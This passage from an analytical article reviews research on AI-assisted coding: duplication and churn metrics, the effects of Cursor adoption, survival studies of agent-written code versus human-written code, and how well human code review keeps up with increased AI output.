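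It is also unclear whether the extra churn is a bad sign. Harding suspects that senior developers take a rough draft from the AI and rewrite it until it's good enough to show a colleague. Someone who works that way will have high churn but may know their code very well by the end.

### 623 million changes, and three figures for duplication

GitClear's largest study, done with GitKraken, which makes repository management tools, covers 623 million changes between 2023 and 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication was 81 percent above its level before AI and that moved lines were down 70 percent. Harding, who wrote the study, said churn had risen "only somewhat".

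Two of the study's three newer measures relate more directly to what a maintainer has to understand. Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year fell by 74 percent from 2023. New commits contained 35 percent fewer calls to other functions, which suggests that developers reuse less existing code. In the shop's refactored code, both fee functions call `delivery_fee`, but a developer who wrote the rule out again in each function would make no such call.

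Code that hides errors became 47 percent more common. If an item in the shop's basket has no price, the original ten lines stop with an error message. A version that treats the missing price as zero keeps running, and a customer may pay for delivery that should have been free. Whoever maintains the code later has to work out whether this behavior is intentional.

GitClear attributes only about a quarter of commits to AI, so AI-assisted commits alone can hardly explain the 70 percent fall in moved lines. If all commits were the same size, and developers moved no lines in the AI-assisted ones but as many as before in the rest, the share of moved lines would have fallen by only 25 percent. For it to fall by 70 percent, the AI-assisted commits would have to contain 70 percent of all changed lines. So either those commits are much larger than the rest, or GitClear fails to recognise a lot of AI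 use, or people also move less code in the commits they write themselves.

The 81 percent is hard to square with some of GitClear's earlier figures for duplication.

| Figure | What GitClear counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| From 8% to 18% | Copied lines as a share of changed lines | 2021 to 2025 |
| Eightfold | Blocks of five or more lines that duplicate adjacent code | During 2024 |
| Up 81% | Runs of five or more repeated lines | "Pre-AI" level to 2026 |

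The range of 8 to 18 percent comes from GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, which attributes it to the study of 211 million lines. But that study's data ends in December 2024, and the 2025 report includes projections, so the 18 percent is probably a forecast. The October slides give a similar figure for 2025, 16.9 percent.

A modest rise in copied lines is compatible with an eightfold rise in copied blocks of five or more lines. Suppose developers copy 1,000 lines in one year, as 320 blocks of three lines and 8 blocks of five. The next year they copy 320 blocks of three lines and 64 of five. Copied lines have risen by 28 percent, to 1,280, while blocks of five or more lines have increased eightfold.

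This doesn't work for the 81 percent figure, because LeadDev describes it as a count of runs of five or more lines too. If such blocks increased eightfold in 2024 and were only 81 percent above the 2023 level in 2026, developers must have removed more than three quarters of them in between. Harding didn't mention any such removal to LeadDev and was only encouraged that duplication hadn't increased as much.

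The 81 percent does fit the shares of copied lines. If the base year is 2023, when 10.5 percent of changed lines were copies, an 81 percent rise gives 19 percent, a little above the value for 2025. GitClear therefore probably changed how it counts blocks after its 2025 report. That report's web page advertises a fourfold rise in cloning, not an eightfold one. I think the share of copied lines has roughly doubled since 2021. If 2023 is the base year, "pre-AI" is a doubtful label for it, since Harding and Kloster estimate that 30 percent of developers were already using Copilot.

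### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

None of these comparisons shows what would have happened in the same projects without AI. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. Developers who use Cursor often save a file of instructions for the agent in their repository. The researchers used that file's date as the adoption date and found 806 GitHub repositories that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, each with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. They compared these with 1,380 repositories that had not adopted Cursor in that period but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity.

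Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project that adopts Cursor goes from 1,000 new lines a month to 1,500, while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect of Cursor is 300 lines, because the project would probably have gained the other 200 anyway. He and colleagues used a refined version for projects that adopt at different times. They fitted a model to the months without Cursor, with a usual level for each repository, a general level for each month, and adjustments for things like the number of contributors. They then used the model to predict each adopter's months after adoption, and averaged the differences between the actual and predicted figures.

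| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | Gone after two months |
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% | Lasting |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Lasting |
| Density of duplicate lines | +7.0% (not significant) | |

In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as they would have without it. The added warnings and complexity remained after this burst ended. The complexity score is meant to capture how hard code is for a person to follow. Much of the rise in warnings came from the projects having more code. In a second model that tracked each project's size over time, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9 percent.

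In the second model, complex code also appears to slow later work, which could explain why the burst was so short. But He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the gain, and it rose by much less. They think many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and gave up. Projects did keep adding lines faster in months when somebody was still editing the instruction file.

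The comparison is valid only if adopters and the other projects would have developed alike without Cursor. Their similar paths before adoption support this, but a team might adopt Cursor just as it starts a big new feature. Many of the projects are also small, with a median of three contributors. At least 382 of the adopters may also have used other AI tools, as may the comparison projects, so the estimates measure what Cursor added to any tools already in use. The versions of Cursor studied are now more than a year old, and firms with compulsory review might catch more of the problems.

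The duplication result is compatible with GitClear's, because He et al. measured the share of duplicate lines in the whole codebase, whereas GitClear measures copying in new changes. A project might have 100,000 lines, of which 5,000 are duplicates, and add 10,000 more. Duplicates would then make up 5.5 percent of the total if 10 percent of the new lines were copies, and 6.4 percent if 20 percent were. Doubling the copying would therefore raise the density of duplicates by only 17 percent, and the margin of error around He et al.'s 7 percent extends about that far. Their checker also usually ignores repeats shorter than ten statements, so it would have missed the shop's three-line clone. They didn't measure churn, so the evidence on rewriting is much weaker than the evidence on complexity.

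### Clones in agents' pull requests

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for duplicates that GitClear misses, namely functions that do the same job with different code. They took 617 pull requests, some by AI agents and some by people, from crewAI, a popular open-source Python project. They used a language model to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar behaviour got similar lists. For each new function, they found the most similar one already in the project, after excluding functions that had only been moved or renamed. A pull request's score was the highest similarity found for any of its new functions, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

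Agents' pull requests had an average redundancy score of 0.29, compared with 0.15 for people's. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents often write new code where they could have reused old code. That may well be right, but a score nearly twice as high doesn't mean twice as many clones. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they scored pull requests that add no functions, and an average as low as 0.15 suggests that many of these scored zero. Suppose half of the agents' pull requests and a quarter of people's add one function, each with a closest match of 0.6, and the rest score zero. The averages are then 0.30 and 0.15, although the agents' functions are no more redundant than people's. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare only pull requests that add functions, preferably in more than one project.

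Complexity looks less worrying in individual pull requests than in the Cursor projects. Huang and colleagues found that just 11 of some 22,300 file changes in a larger set of Python projects had high-risk complexity, six made by people and five by agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a case study of a single project in which agents' pull requests changed complexity less often than people's did. The results may differ partly because He and colleagues followed whole projects for months, long enough for small additions to pile up. They also used a different complexity score and studied developers using an AI in their editor, whose code may never go through a pull request.

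## Is code written by AI agents changed sooner than code written by people?

On the whole, developers do not change code from AI agents sooner than code that people wrote in the same projects. Code from some agents, mainly GitHub Copilot, seems to last somewhat longer. Agents' code may need more bug fixes, but the evidence is mixed, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers count.

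GitClear's churn figures combine lines written by agents and by people, so they can't be used to compare the two. Researchers have to identify the lines agents added to a project, follow each one after the merge, and compare it with lines people added to the same project. They mostly do this in public GitHub repositories, where agents leave traces such as a bot account or a co-author trailer.

### Following a line of code

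The usual method is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measures a line's life from when its pull request is merged to when a later commit changes or deletes the line. Lines still unchanged when the study ends are called censored, because the researchers know only that the lines lasted at least that long.

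Take the online shop's ten lines of delivery code. On day 4 the developer changed two of them. On about day 34 a colleague's refactoring changed or deleted four of the remaining eight and moved two others to a new file unaltered. The standard estimate of survival, named after Kaplan and Meier, multiplies one factor for each day on which something changed:

(1 − 2/10) × (1 − 4/8) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

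In each factor, the number of lines that changed that day is divided by the number still unchanged just before. Dividing the number of lines still unchanged at the end by ten would also give 40 percent, but that doesn't work when the study can follow some lines only briefly. The Kaplan-Meier method counts a line merged three weeks before the end as unchanged for three weeks, then drops it from the calculation.

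The 40 percent figure also depends on the researchers following the two moved lines into the new file. If they count a move as a change, only 20 percent survive. If they match lines by number alone, they find a new import statement where `def parcel_fee(order):` used to be and count that line as changed too, though nobody edited it.

Researchers compare agents with people by estimating a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that an unchanged line will change on a given day. If 10 in 1,000 of people's unchanged lines change that day and 8 in 1,000 of agents' lines do, the hazard ratio is 0.8. If 30 percent of people's lines change within a year, a constant hazard ratio of 0.8 would mean that about 25 percent of agents' lines do, and a constant ratio of 1.49 would mean that about 41 percent do. Each estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval, and if the interval includes 1, the data are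 compatible with no difference.

### Five studies that disagree

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compares its work with five other studies, by Popescu and colleagues, Sawada and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Xia and Miller (*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, 2026), and Kraishan (*Not All Agents Are Equal*, 2026).

| Study | What the researchers followed | For how long | Result |
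|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Lines added by a pull request's first commit | Up to 3 weeks | People's lines last longer than any agent's, by a small margin |
| Xia and Miller | Single lines | Up to 13 months | No clear difference overall, but more corrections to agents' lines |
| Kraishan | The most-changed file in each pull request | 90 days | Less churn for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, about the same for Codex and Devin |
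| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests | 30 days | Agents' work more often needs a fix, usually by the same agent |
| Sawada and colleagues | Files created by AI or people | 6 months | People do about 83% of the maintenance of AI-created files |

Xia and Miller tracked every line that agents and people added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, and compared lines only within the same repository. At any given moment, an agent's line was an estimated 11 percent more likely to change than a person's (hazard ratio 1.11), but the confidence interval ranged from 15 percent less likely to 45 percent more likely (0.85 to 1.45).

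Of the lines written by agents, 75.8 percent survived to the end of the study, compared with 65.6 percent of those written by people. At least part of this gap arises because agents' lines were younger on average and had less time to change. If every line had a 5 percent chance of changing each month, 77 percent would survive five months, but only 63 percent would survive nine.

Xia and Miller also sorted the later commits by purpose. For corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, the hazard ratio was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. The absolute difference was small. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of people's. Agents' commits also introduced 1.51 times as many serious security scanner warnings per changed line of source code, a measure that doesn't depend on how anyone reads a commit message.

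Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that the odds of a verified fix to the same file within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. If 10 percent of people's pull requests needed such a fix, about 15 percent of agents' would.

Kraishan studied 37,623 pull requests, most of them by five agents. For each merged pull request, he counted later commits to its most-changed file and divided the count by the number of lines the pull request had changed. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, while a person's changed 52. At those sizes, three later commits work out to 0.6 and 5.8 per 100 lines, so dividing by size could produce nearly the whole gap. Without the division, Claude Code's files received negligibly fewer commits than people's.

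Kraishan's count of reverts doesn't have this problem. Reverts followed 11.5 percent of people's pull requests, 6.1 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent of those by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks. The rates for the other three agents were not clearly different from the rate for people. But Kraishan identified reverts by their commit messages and looked only at commits to that one file, so some of these reverts may have undone somebody else's change. Developers may also give Codex easier tasks than they give Devin.

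### One set of lines, 88 analyses

The five studies use different projects, agents and methods, so their results alone don't show whether they differ because of the code or because of how it was measured. Rahman and colleagues therefore analysed one set of lines in many ways. The set contains the 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests added to 215 open-source repositories. Agents opened 1,470 of the pull requests and people opened 1,332. All were merged before August 2025, and the researchers followed the lines until the end of that year.

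The researchers classed Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as human-supervised agents, which developers direct and review to varying degrees. They classed Devin, to which developers hand whole tasks, as fully autonomous. The researchers then varied nine choices that any such study requires.

| Choice | What it changed |
|---|---|
| How to follow a line | In a manual check, 36% of the modifications found by line number were real, compared with 99% when following each line through moves |
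| Which files to keep | 46.5% of people's lines changed if third-party and generated files were included, 25.0% if not |
| What to count | Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 per line, 1.19 if each pull request counted once, and 1.56 per block of consecutive lines |
| What is a modification | 14% of classifiable changes to Devin's lines altered only names, values or formatting, compared with 6% for people's |
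| How to infer a change's purpose | Keyword rules found that people change Devin's code for different reasons; language models didn't |
| Where to compare | The hazard ratio for supervised agents was 0.89 across all repositories and 0.81 within the same ones |
| How to calculate uncertainty | Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 analyses, or in 3 |
| How long to follow the code | Requiring eight months of follow-up raised Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.70 |
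| Who made the change | Counting co-author trailers lowered people's share of later changes from 87.7% to 83.7% |

One pull request explains much of the variation in Devin's results. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, or 41.7 percent of all Devin lines excluding third-party and generated code. Only 4.8 percent of those lines changed, so if every line counts equally, this pull request makes Devin's code look durable. Without it, Devin's hazard ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42. The eight-month requirement has a similar effect because it excludes every pull request merged after about the end of April 2025, including this one.

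Whether to count lines or pull requests depends on whether the reader wants to know how much of the codebase will change or what usually happens to a contribution. In their earlier study of the same pull requests, Rahman and colleagues counted each one once and found a hazard ratio of 0.83 for all agents together. When every line counted equally, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

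The researchers combined the choices that affect survival into 88 complete analyses, or specifications. The table shows how many of them had a significant difference between agents' code and people's code.

| Code from | Comparison | Lasts longer | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised agents | Across repositories | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Human-supervised agents | Within repositories | 11 | 10 | 1 |
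| Devin | Across repositories | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin | Within repositories | 0 | 22 | 0 |

For human-supervised agents, 42 of the 44 hazard ratios are below 1, meaning that the agents' code lasted longer than people's before being changed. To see how often chance alone would give such a result, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the "agent" and "person" labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. The shuffled labels rarely produced as many ratios below 1 as the real labels did.

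Most of this effect comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any moment than people's lines in the same repositories. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all include 1. The data had only 31 pull requests from Claude Code and 44 from Cursor, so the study provides little evidence about either. All of these agents have changed a good deal since mid-2025.

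### Why 644,177 lines are not 644,177 pieces of evidence

The choice of how to calculate uncertainty, listed in the table, has the largest effect on Devin's results. Without third-party and generated files, the study has 644,177 lines. The simplest way to calculate a confidence interval treats each line as an independent observation, but lines in one project often change together. In the lingo.dev project, for example, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic style check. The simple method counts that one decision by one team as 128 separate events.

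Suppose Devin has written 1,000 lines in each of ten repositories. One team adopts a new formatting tool, which changes all 1,000 lines in its repository, and nothing changes in the other nine. Ten percent of Devin's lines have changed. If each line had changed independently, that figure would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But all the changes came from one team's decision, and with ten other repositories the result could easily have been 0 or 20 percent.

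Clustering the errors by repository allows for lines in the same repository changing together. This leaves the estimate the same but widens the interval around it. For Devin's lines across all repositories, the hazard ratio of 0.90 has an interval from 0.88 to 0.91 if the lines are treated as independent, and from 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering. The first interval would be strong evidence that Devin's code lasts longer than people's, but the second is compatible with Devin's lines changing at anywhere from less than half to nearly twice the rate of people's.

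This is why Devin's code changes sooner in only 3 of the 22 cross-repository analyses, down from 15. Shuffling the labels would produce about three such results by chance. None of the within-repository analyses show Devin's code changing sooner, but only 31 repositories contain both Devin's code and people's. Rahman and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the rate of people's. They could easily have missed a smaller difference, even one large enough to matter to a team's budget.

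The researchers also applied approximations of the five other study designs to their own lines. Popescu and colleagues' design again showed Claude Code's and Devin's lines changing sooner than people's, and Kraishan's again showed less churn for Copilot. These differences mostly disappeared when lines were compared within the same repository, except that Copilot's lines lasted longer. Xia and Miller had already compared code within repositories and clustered their errors, and their main result held up, with a hazard ratio of 0.92 for all agents together and no significant difference.

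### Who makes the later changes, and why

Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes is less certain because they inferred each commit's purpose mainly from words in its message, using a language model for unclear cases. The commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines shows how keywords can mislead. Its message begins with "fix:", so the keyword rules tested by Rahman and colleagues classified it as a bug fix, but two of three language models classified it as an improvement to existing code.

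In Rahman and colleagues' data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when changes were labeled mainly by keywords and 1.37 when language models labeled them. Neither result was statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for the language models' errors, about one in four commits that changed code fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written that code.

That doesn't refute Xia and Miller, whose rules may be better. Their labels matched a person's almost perfectly in a check of 100 commits, whereas Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules agreed only moderately with human labels. The security scanner's results and the verified fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study also suggest that agents' code has more faults. Agents' code more likely than not needed somewhat more correction in these projects, but a figure as precise as 49 percent deserves little confidence.

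Sawada and colleagues found that people do about 83 percent of the maintenance on AI-created files, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code makes 69.6 percent of the fixes. Both can be true because fixes are only part of maintenance. For example, agents' code might receive 100 later changes, of which 10 are fixes. If the agent makes 7 of the fixes and 10 of the other 90 changes, people still make 83 of the 100.

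Rahman and colleagues found much the same pattern. People made 87.7 percent of the commits that changed agents' code. When agents changed that code, they almost always changed code they had written themselves. Devin usually changed its own code within days, often to continue the same task, whereas Copilot typically did so after about six weeks.

Xia and Miller report that agents made nearly half of the changes to agents' lines, a much larger share than Rahman and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that Xia and Miller chose projects where agents contribute regularly and followed them until May 2026, five months longer than Rahman and colleagues did. If agents' share is growing, agents will both write and revise more and more lines.

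### Projects differ more than authors

Projects can differ widely even when the average hazard ratio is near 1, so the average is a poor guide to any one project. In one repository in Rahman and colleagues' data, 17 percent of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93 percent of people's. In another, 73 percent of the agents' lines changed, compared with 1 percent of people's, although the agents had written only 30 lines there.

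Xia and Miller tried to explain the differences with six characteristics of the projects. Only one, the share of pull requests merged without review, had a significant effect. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the hazard ratio of agents' lines relative to people's rose by about 6 percent. This fits the idea that review catches problems somebody would otherwise have to fix later. But the result only just reaches significance, and all six characteristics together explain about 6 percent of the variation. Projects that skip review may also rewrite a lot of code for other reasons, such as being young, hurried or experimental.

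Xia and Miller think weak testing has a similar effect, but they estimated a higher hazard ratio for agents' lines in projects that changed more test files. The difference was not statistically significant.

The study also followed projects from month to month. When agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a fix were about 8 percent higher. This also held for commits made by people, so the result wasn't only due to agents fixing their own code. As with the reviews, the comparison can't show that the agents' code caused the extra fixes.

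### What a long life means

A line of code can go unchanged because it is correct, but also because nobody runs it, its faults haven't surfaced yet, or nobody on the team understands it well enough to risk changing it. A program that is dead in Naur's sense, still running though nobody understands it any more, could therefore have a high survival rate.

Rahman and colleagues tested one of these explanations, that agents' code lasts only because its faults surface late. If so, bug fixes should make up a clearly larger share of the commits that eventually change agents' code than of those that change people's. The shares were 35.6 percent for agents' code and 32.5 percent for people's, too close to support the explanation. However, the researchers labelled these commits with keyword rules and had only five months of follow-up for the most recent code. The test also can't detect code that people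 are afraid to change, since it produces no commits to classify.

How soon a line of code is changed depends largely on where it is in the codebase. The researchers tried to predict, at the time of the merge, which files containing agents' changes would later be modified. A simple model that used only a file's size and the number of recent changes to it ranked a modified file above an unmodified one about 78 percent of the time. The best models that used the words in the code did so only 70 percent of the time. A rule about delivery fees is likely to change with the next promotion, whereas a script that prints the yearly tax report may stay the same for years, even if it is wrong.

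Agents' code lasts longer partly because of the files it is in. Lines in test files, for example, change less often than others. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for each file's history, the overall hazard ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.88. Their data also include only merged pull requests, and reviewers reject agents' work more often than people's, so the comparison leaves out the weakest agent code.

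How long code survives unchanged is a poor guide to whether a team understands it. A developer who changes a line usually has to work out what it does first. If an agent wrote the line, a reviewer approved it without comment and nobody has touched it since, a survival study counts it as a success, but perhaps no one has ever read it closely.

### How churn can rise while code lasts as long as before

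Young code changes faster than old code, whoever wrote it. This is one reason churn could rise as AI tools spread, as GitClear found, even if agents' lines don't change sooner than people's. In Rahman and colleagues' data, nearly 10 percent of people's lines changed within 30 days of the merge. By the end of the study, at least four months later, 25 percent had changed, which means an average of at most about 4 percent of lines a month after the first month.

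Suppose a project has 100,000 old lines, 1 percent of which change each month, and 5,000 young lines, 10 percent of which change each month. Then the team starts using agents, and the number of young lines triples.

| | Changes to old lines | Changes to young lines | Young code's share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 young lines | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| 15,000 young lines | 1,000 | 1,500 | 60% |

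Young code's share of all changes nearly doubles, even though neither rate has changed and agents' lines may last exactly as long as people's. Projects that adopted Cursor had such a jump in new code in the first month, so it is realistic, at least for a short time.

The arithmetic can't explain all of the rise that GitClear measured. The team in the example changes a constant 10 percent of its young lines each month, but in Harding and Kloster's data churn also rose as a share of added lines. Either developers started to rewrite new code sooner, or the growing number of repositories in the sample changed the average. The survival studies give little reason to attribute the rise to agents' lines being changed sooner than people's. Rahman and colleagues found that 8.3 percent of the supervised agents' lines, 12.0 percent of Devin's and 9.6 percent of people's were changed within 14 days of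 the merge, about the same window as GitClear's.

The people who maintain the project in the example have more work in any case. They have to keep up with 2,500 changes to existing lines each month instead of 1,500, and they have 10,000 more new lines to learn.

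## Can human reviewers keep up with the volume of changes?

The evidence so far suggests that human reviewers can't keep up where output grows fastest. At one firm that doubled its output per developer, the typical reviewer wrote no more reviews with comments than before, and most of the extra changes were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human at all. Established open-source AI projects still review about the same share of changes as in early 2024, but their reviewers leave roughly half as many comments per line, or fewer. The firm's records show no jump in faults, though the available measures would miss many of them.

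### A firm that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month within a year. The company, which sells a customer support platform to businesses, let its developers use AI tools as much as they wanted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The lead researcher, Hao He, also led the study of projects that adopted Cursor.

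The company roughly reached its target in April 2026, when the average active developer opened 44.3 requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The share of requests that the company labels as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent.

To estimate how much of the growth came from AI, the researchers used difference-in-differences, as in the Cursor study. This time they followed individual developers from before their first use of an AI tool and compared them with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

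By this method, a developer's output rose about 12 percent when they adopted AI and kept growing as they used it more, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone in the same months. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. But reviewers had to handle the extra requests, whatever their cause.

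The median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had more requests to read, and the requests were typically longer.

### Three times as many requests

The company's total requests grew 3.1 times between early 2025 and April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. As a result, there were about twice as many requests per reviewer.

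The company could not easily have closed the gap between requests and reviewers by hiring more developers, because they would have added requests as well as reviewers. If volume grew 3.1 times and output per developer 2.09 times, the number of active developers must have grown about 1.5 times, as fast as the number of reviewers. The gap arose because each developer wrote about twice as much.

The next table converts the shares that He and colleagues report into counts. It starts from 100 requests in early 2025, which had grown to 310 by April 2026.

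| What the request received | Share at the start | Share in April 2026 | Count at the start | Count in April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
| Substantive review | About 39% | About 21% | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | About 50% | About 50% | 50 | 155 | 3.1 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
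| Automated review | About 19% | About 84% | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

Some of the shares are approximate, so the rows don't add up exactly, and many requests received both a human and an automated review.

The counts are correct only if the starting shares and the starting volume describe the same months. The starting volume is from January to April 2025, but He and colleagues give no date for the starting shares. If people reviewed 85 percent of requests in early 2025, the number without human review grew 6.6 times instead of nine, and the number with human review still grew about 2.5 times.

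The counts agree with a separate measurement. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the counts imply that each reviewer, on average, wrote about 11 percent more commented reviews and gave about twice as many silent approvals. He and colleagues also followed the median reviewer, whose commented reviews stayed at about three a month while silent approvals roughly doubled.

People at this company therefore reviewed far more requests than before, and even the number of substantive reviews rose by about two thirds, but the number of requests grew faster. Only 16 percent of all requests had no automated review, so automated reviewers covered at least half of the requests that people skipped.

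Requests with the AI label were as likely to get a human review as other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9 percent more human comments. He and colleagues take this as a sign of closer engagement, because the number of revision rounds didn't rise. The extra comments could also be questions from reviewers who found the changes harder to follow.

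All of this describes one company over one period. He and his colleagues consider it an unusually favorable place for AI, with many new repositories and unlimited tool budgets, so few other firms should expect their output to double. Reviewers should face less pressure where output grows less.

### A slow queue and a way around it

After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-labeled requests took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge. The AI-labeled tasks may still have been harder in ways that the size of a change doesn't capture.

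Delays also grew across the company at first. He and his colleagues measured the time from the first commit on a request to its merge. The 90th percentile, the time within which nine out of ten merged requests were finished, rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026.

The overall figure fell because fewer requests went through substantive review, not because reviewers became faster. Late in the study, the company began sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval instead. For requests with a substantive review, the 90th-percentile time was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked at about 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

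Average review time can fall even as substantive reviews get slower, if fewer requests receive one. Suppose half of all requests get a substantive review and take 60 hours, while the other half take 10. The average is 35 hours. If only a fifth then get a substantive review and take 70 hours, while the rest still take 10, the average drops to 22 hours. A manager who watches only the average would think the bottleneck had gone.

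### What reverts and follow-up fixes miss

If thinner review had let many more faults through, developers should have had to undo or repair a larger share of changes. He and colleagues found no sign of this, and the share of requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. They estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many requests overall.

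They also checked whether developers soon had to fix their own work. In the week after merging an AI-labeled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another pull request, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. Developers apparently merge AI-labeled pull requests in busy weeks, and the difference between the two increases could easily be chance.

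These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but the follow-up measure is crude. It counts any bug fix by the same author in the same repository, whether or not it relates to the original request. About 45 percent of requests had such a fix within seven days, which is to be expected when developers open about ten requests a week. So many unrelated fixes could make a real increase in repairs hard to see.

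In the same study, however, developers at April 2026 levels of AI use opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many requests overall. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues can't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones. Part of the rise may also come from AI tools giving requests more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to recognize.

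The online shop's delivery rule wrongly charged a fee on orders of exactly 50 euros. If a reviewer approves the code without comment, a customer complains on day four, and the author changes `>` to `>=`, the follow-up measure counts the repair. It doesn't count the repair if a colleague makes it or if the first complaint comes in week three. Neither measure detects the error if customers pay the fee and never complain, and neither shows that the rule exists in two places, which a reviewer could have pointed out.

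A steady revert rate also can't show whether anyone still understands the code. To find out, researchers need experiments in which people have to explain or repair it.

### What reviewers report

Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, particularly if an automated reviewer has already pointed out the small mistakes. How often this happened can't be determined from the company's records, but researchers elsewhere asked reviewers directly. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026.

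| Since AI-assisted coding began | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews has become harder | 56% | 22% |
| Requests are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Authors can't explain or justify a change more often | 49% | 26% |
| My review has shifted towards design and intent | 71% | 14% |

The last row gives some support to the harmless explanation of silent approvals. Several interviewees said that AI tools now remove many small errors before a person looks at the code, so reviewers can think about its design. But others said they concentrated on the big picture because they had no time for the rest. One said of colleagues under deadline pressure that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

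The survey relies on recollections from one company, and at most about 9 percent of those invited took part. Developers who struggle with reviews may have been more willing to answer. Still, the results are consistent with records from the firm in He and colleagues' study, where reviewers approved more changes and commented on a smaller share.

Some reviewers cope by choosing which requests to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they were more willing to review AI-written requests with a limited scope, a clear reason for the change, and an author who answered questions and took responsibility for the code. Reviewers who choose this way will skip some of the least explained requests. If reviewers instead skip the safest changes, that would help explain the flat revert rate. He and colleagues' data don't show which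 was more common.

### Open-source AI projects

Public repositories show whether review declined outside companies with such targets. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared reviews from early 2024, before coding agents left traces in these repositories, with reviews from October 2025 to June 2026. The comparison was meant to show the need for their main proposal, covered in a later section, to test developers on their own work.

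The study treated a request as AI-written if it carried a trace such as a commit trailer or a bot account. By the end, about 17 percent of requests did. It put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had merged at least 300 requests in a single quarter.

The table leaves out the busy accounts. The figures per request follow from the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues published.

| Merged requests | January–March 2024 | June 2026, with AI traces | June 2026, without AI traces |
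|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, every request counted equally | 77% | 71% | 79% |
| Reviewed by a person, projects weighted by contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
| Changed lines per reviewed request | 366 | 772 | 603 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Human comments per reviewed request | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

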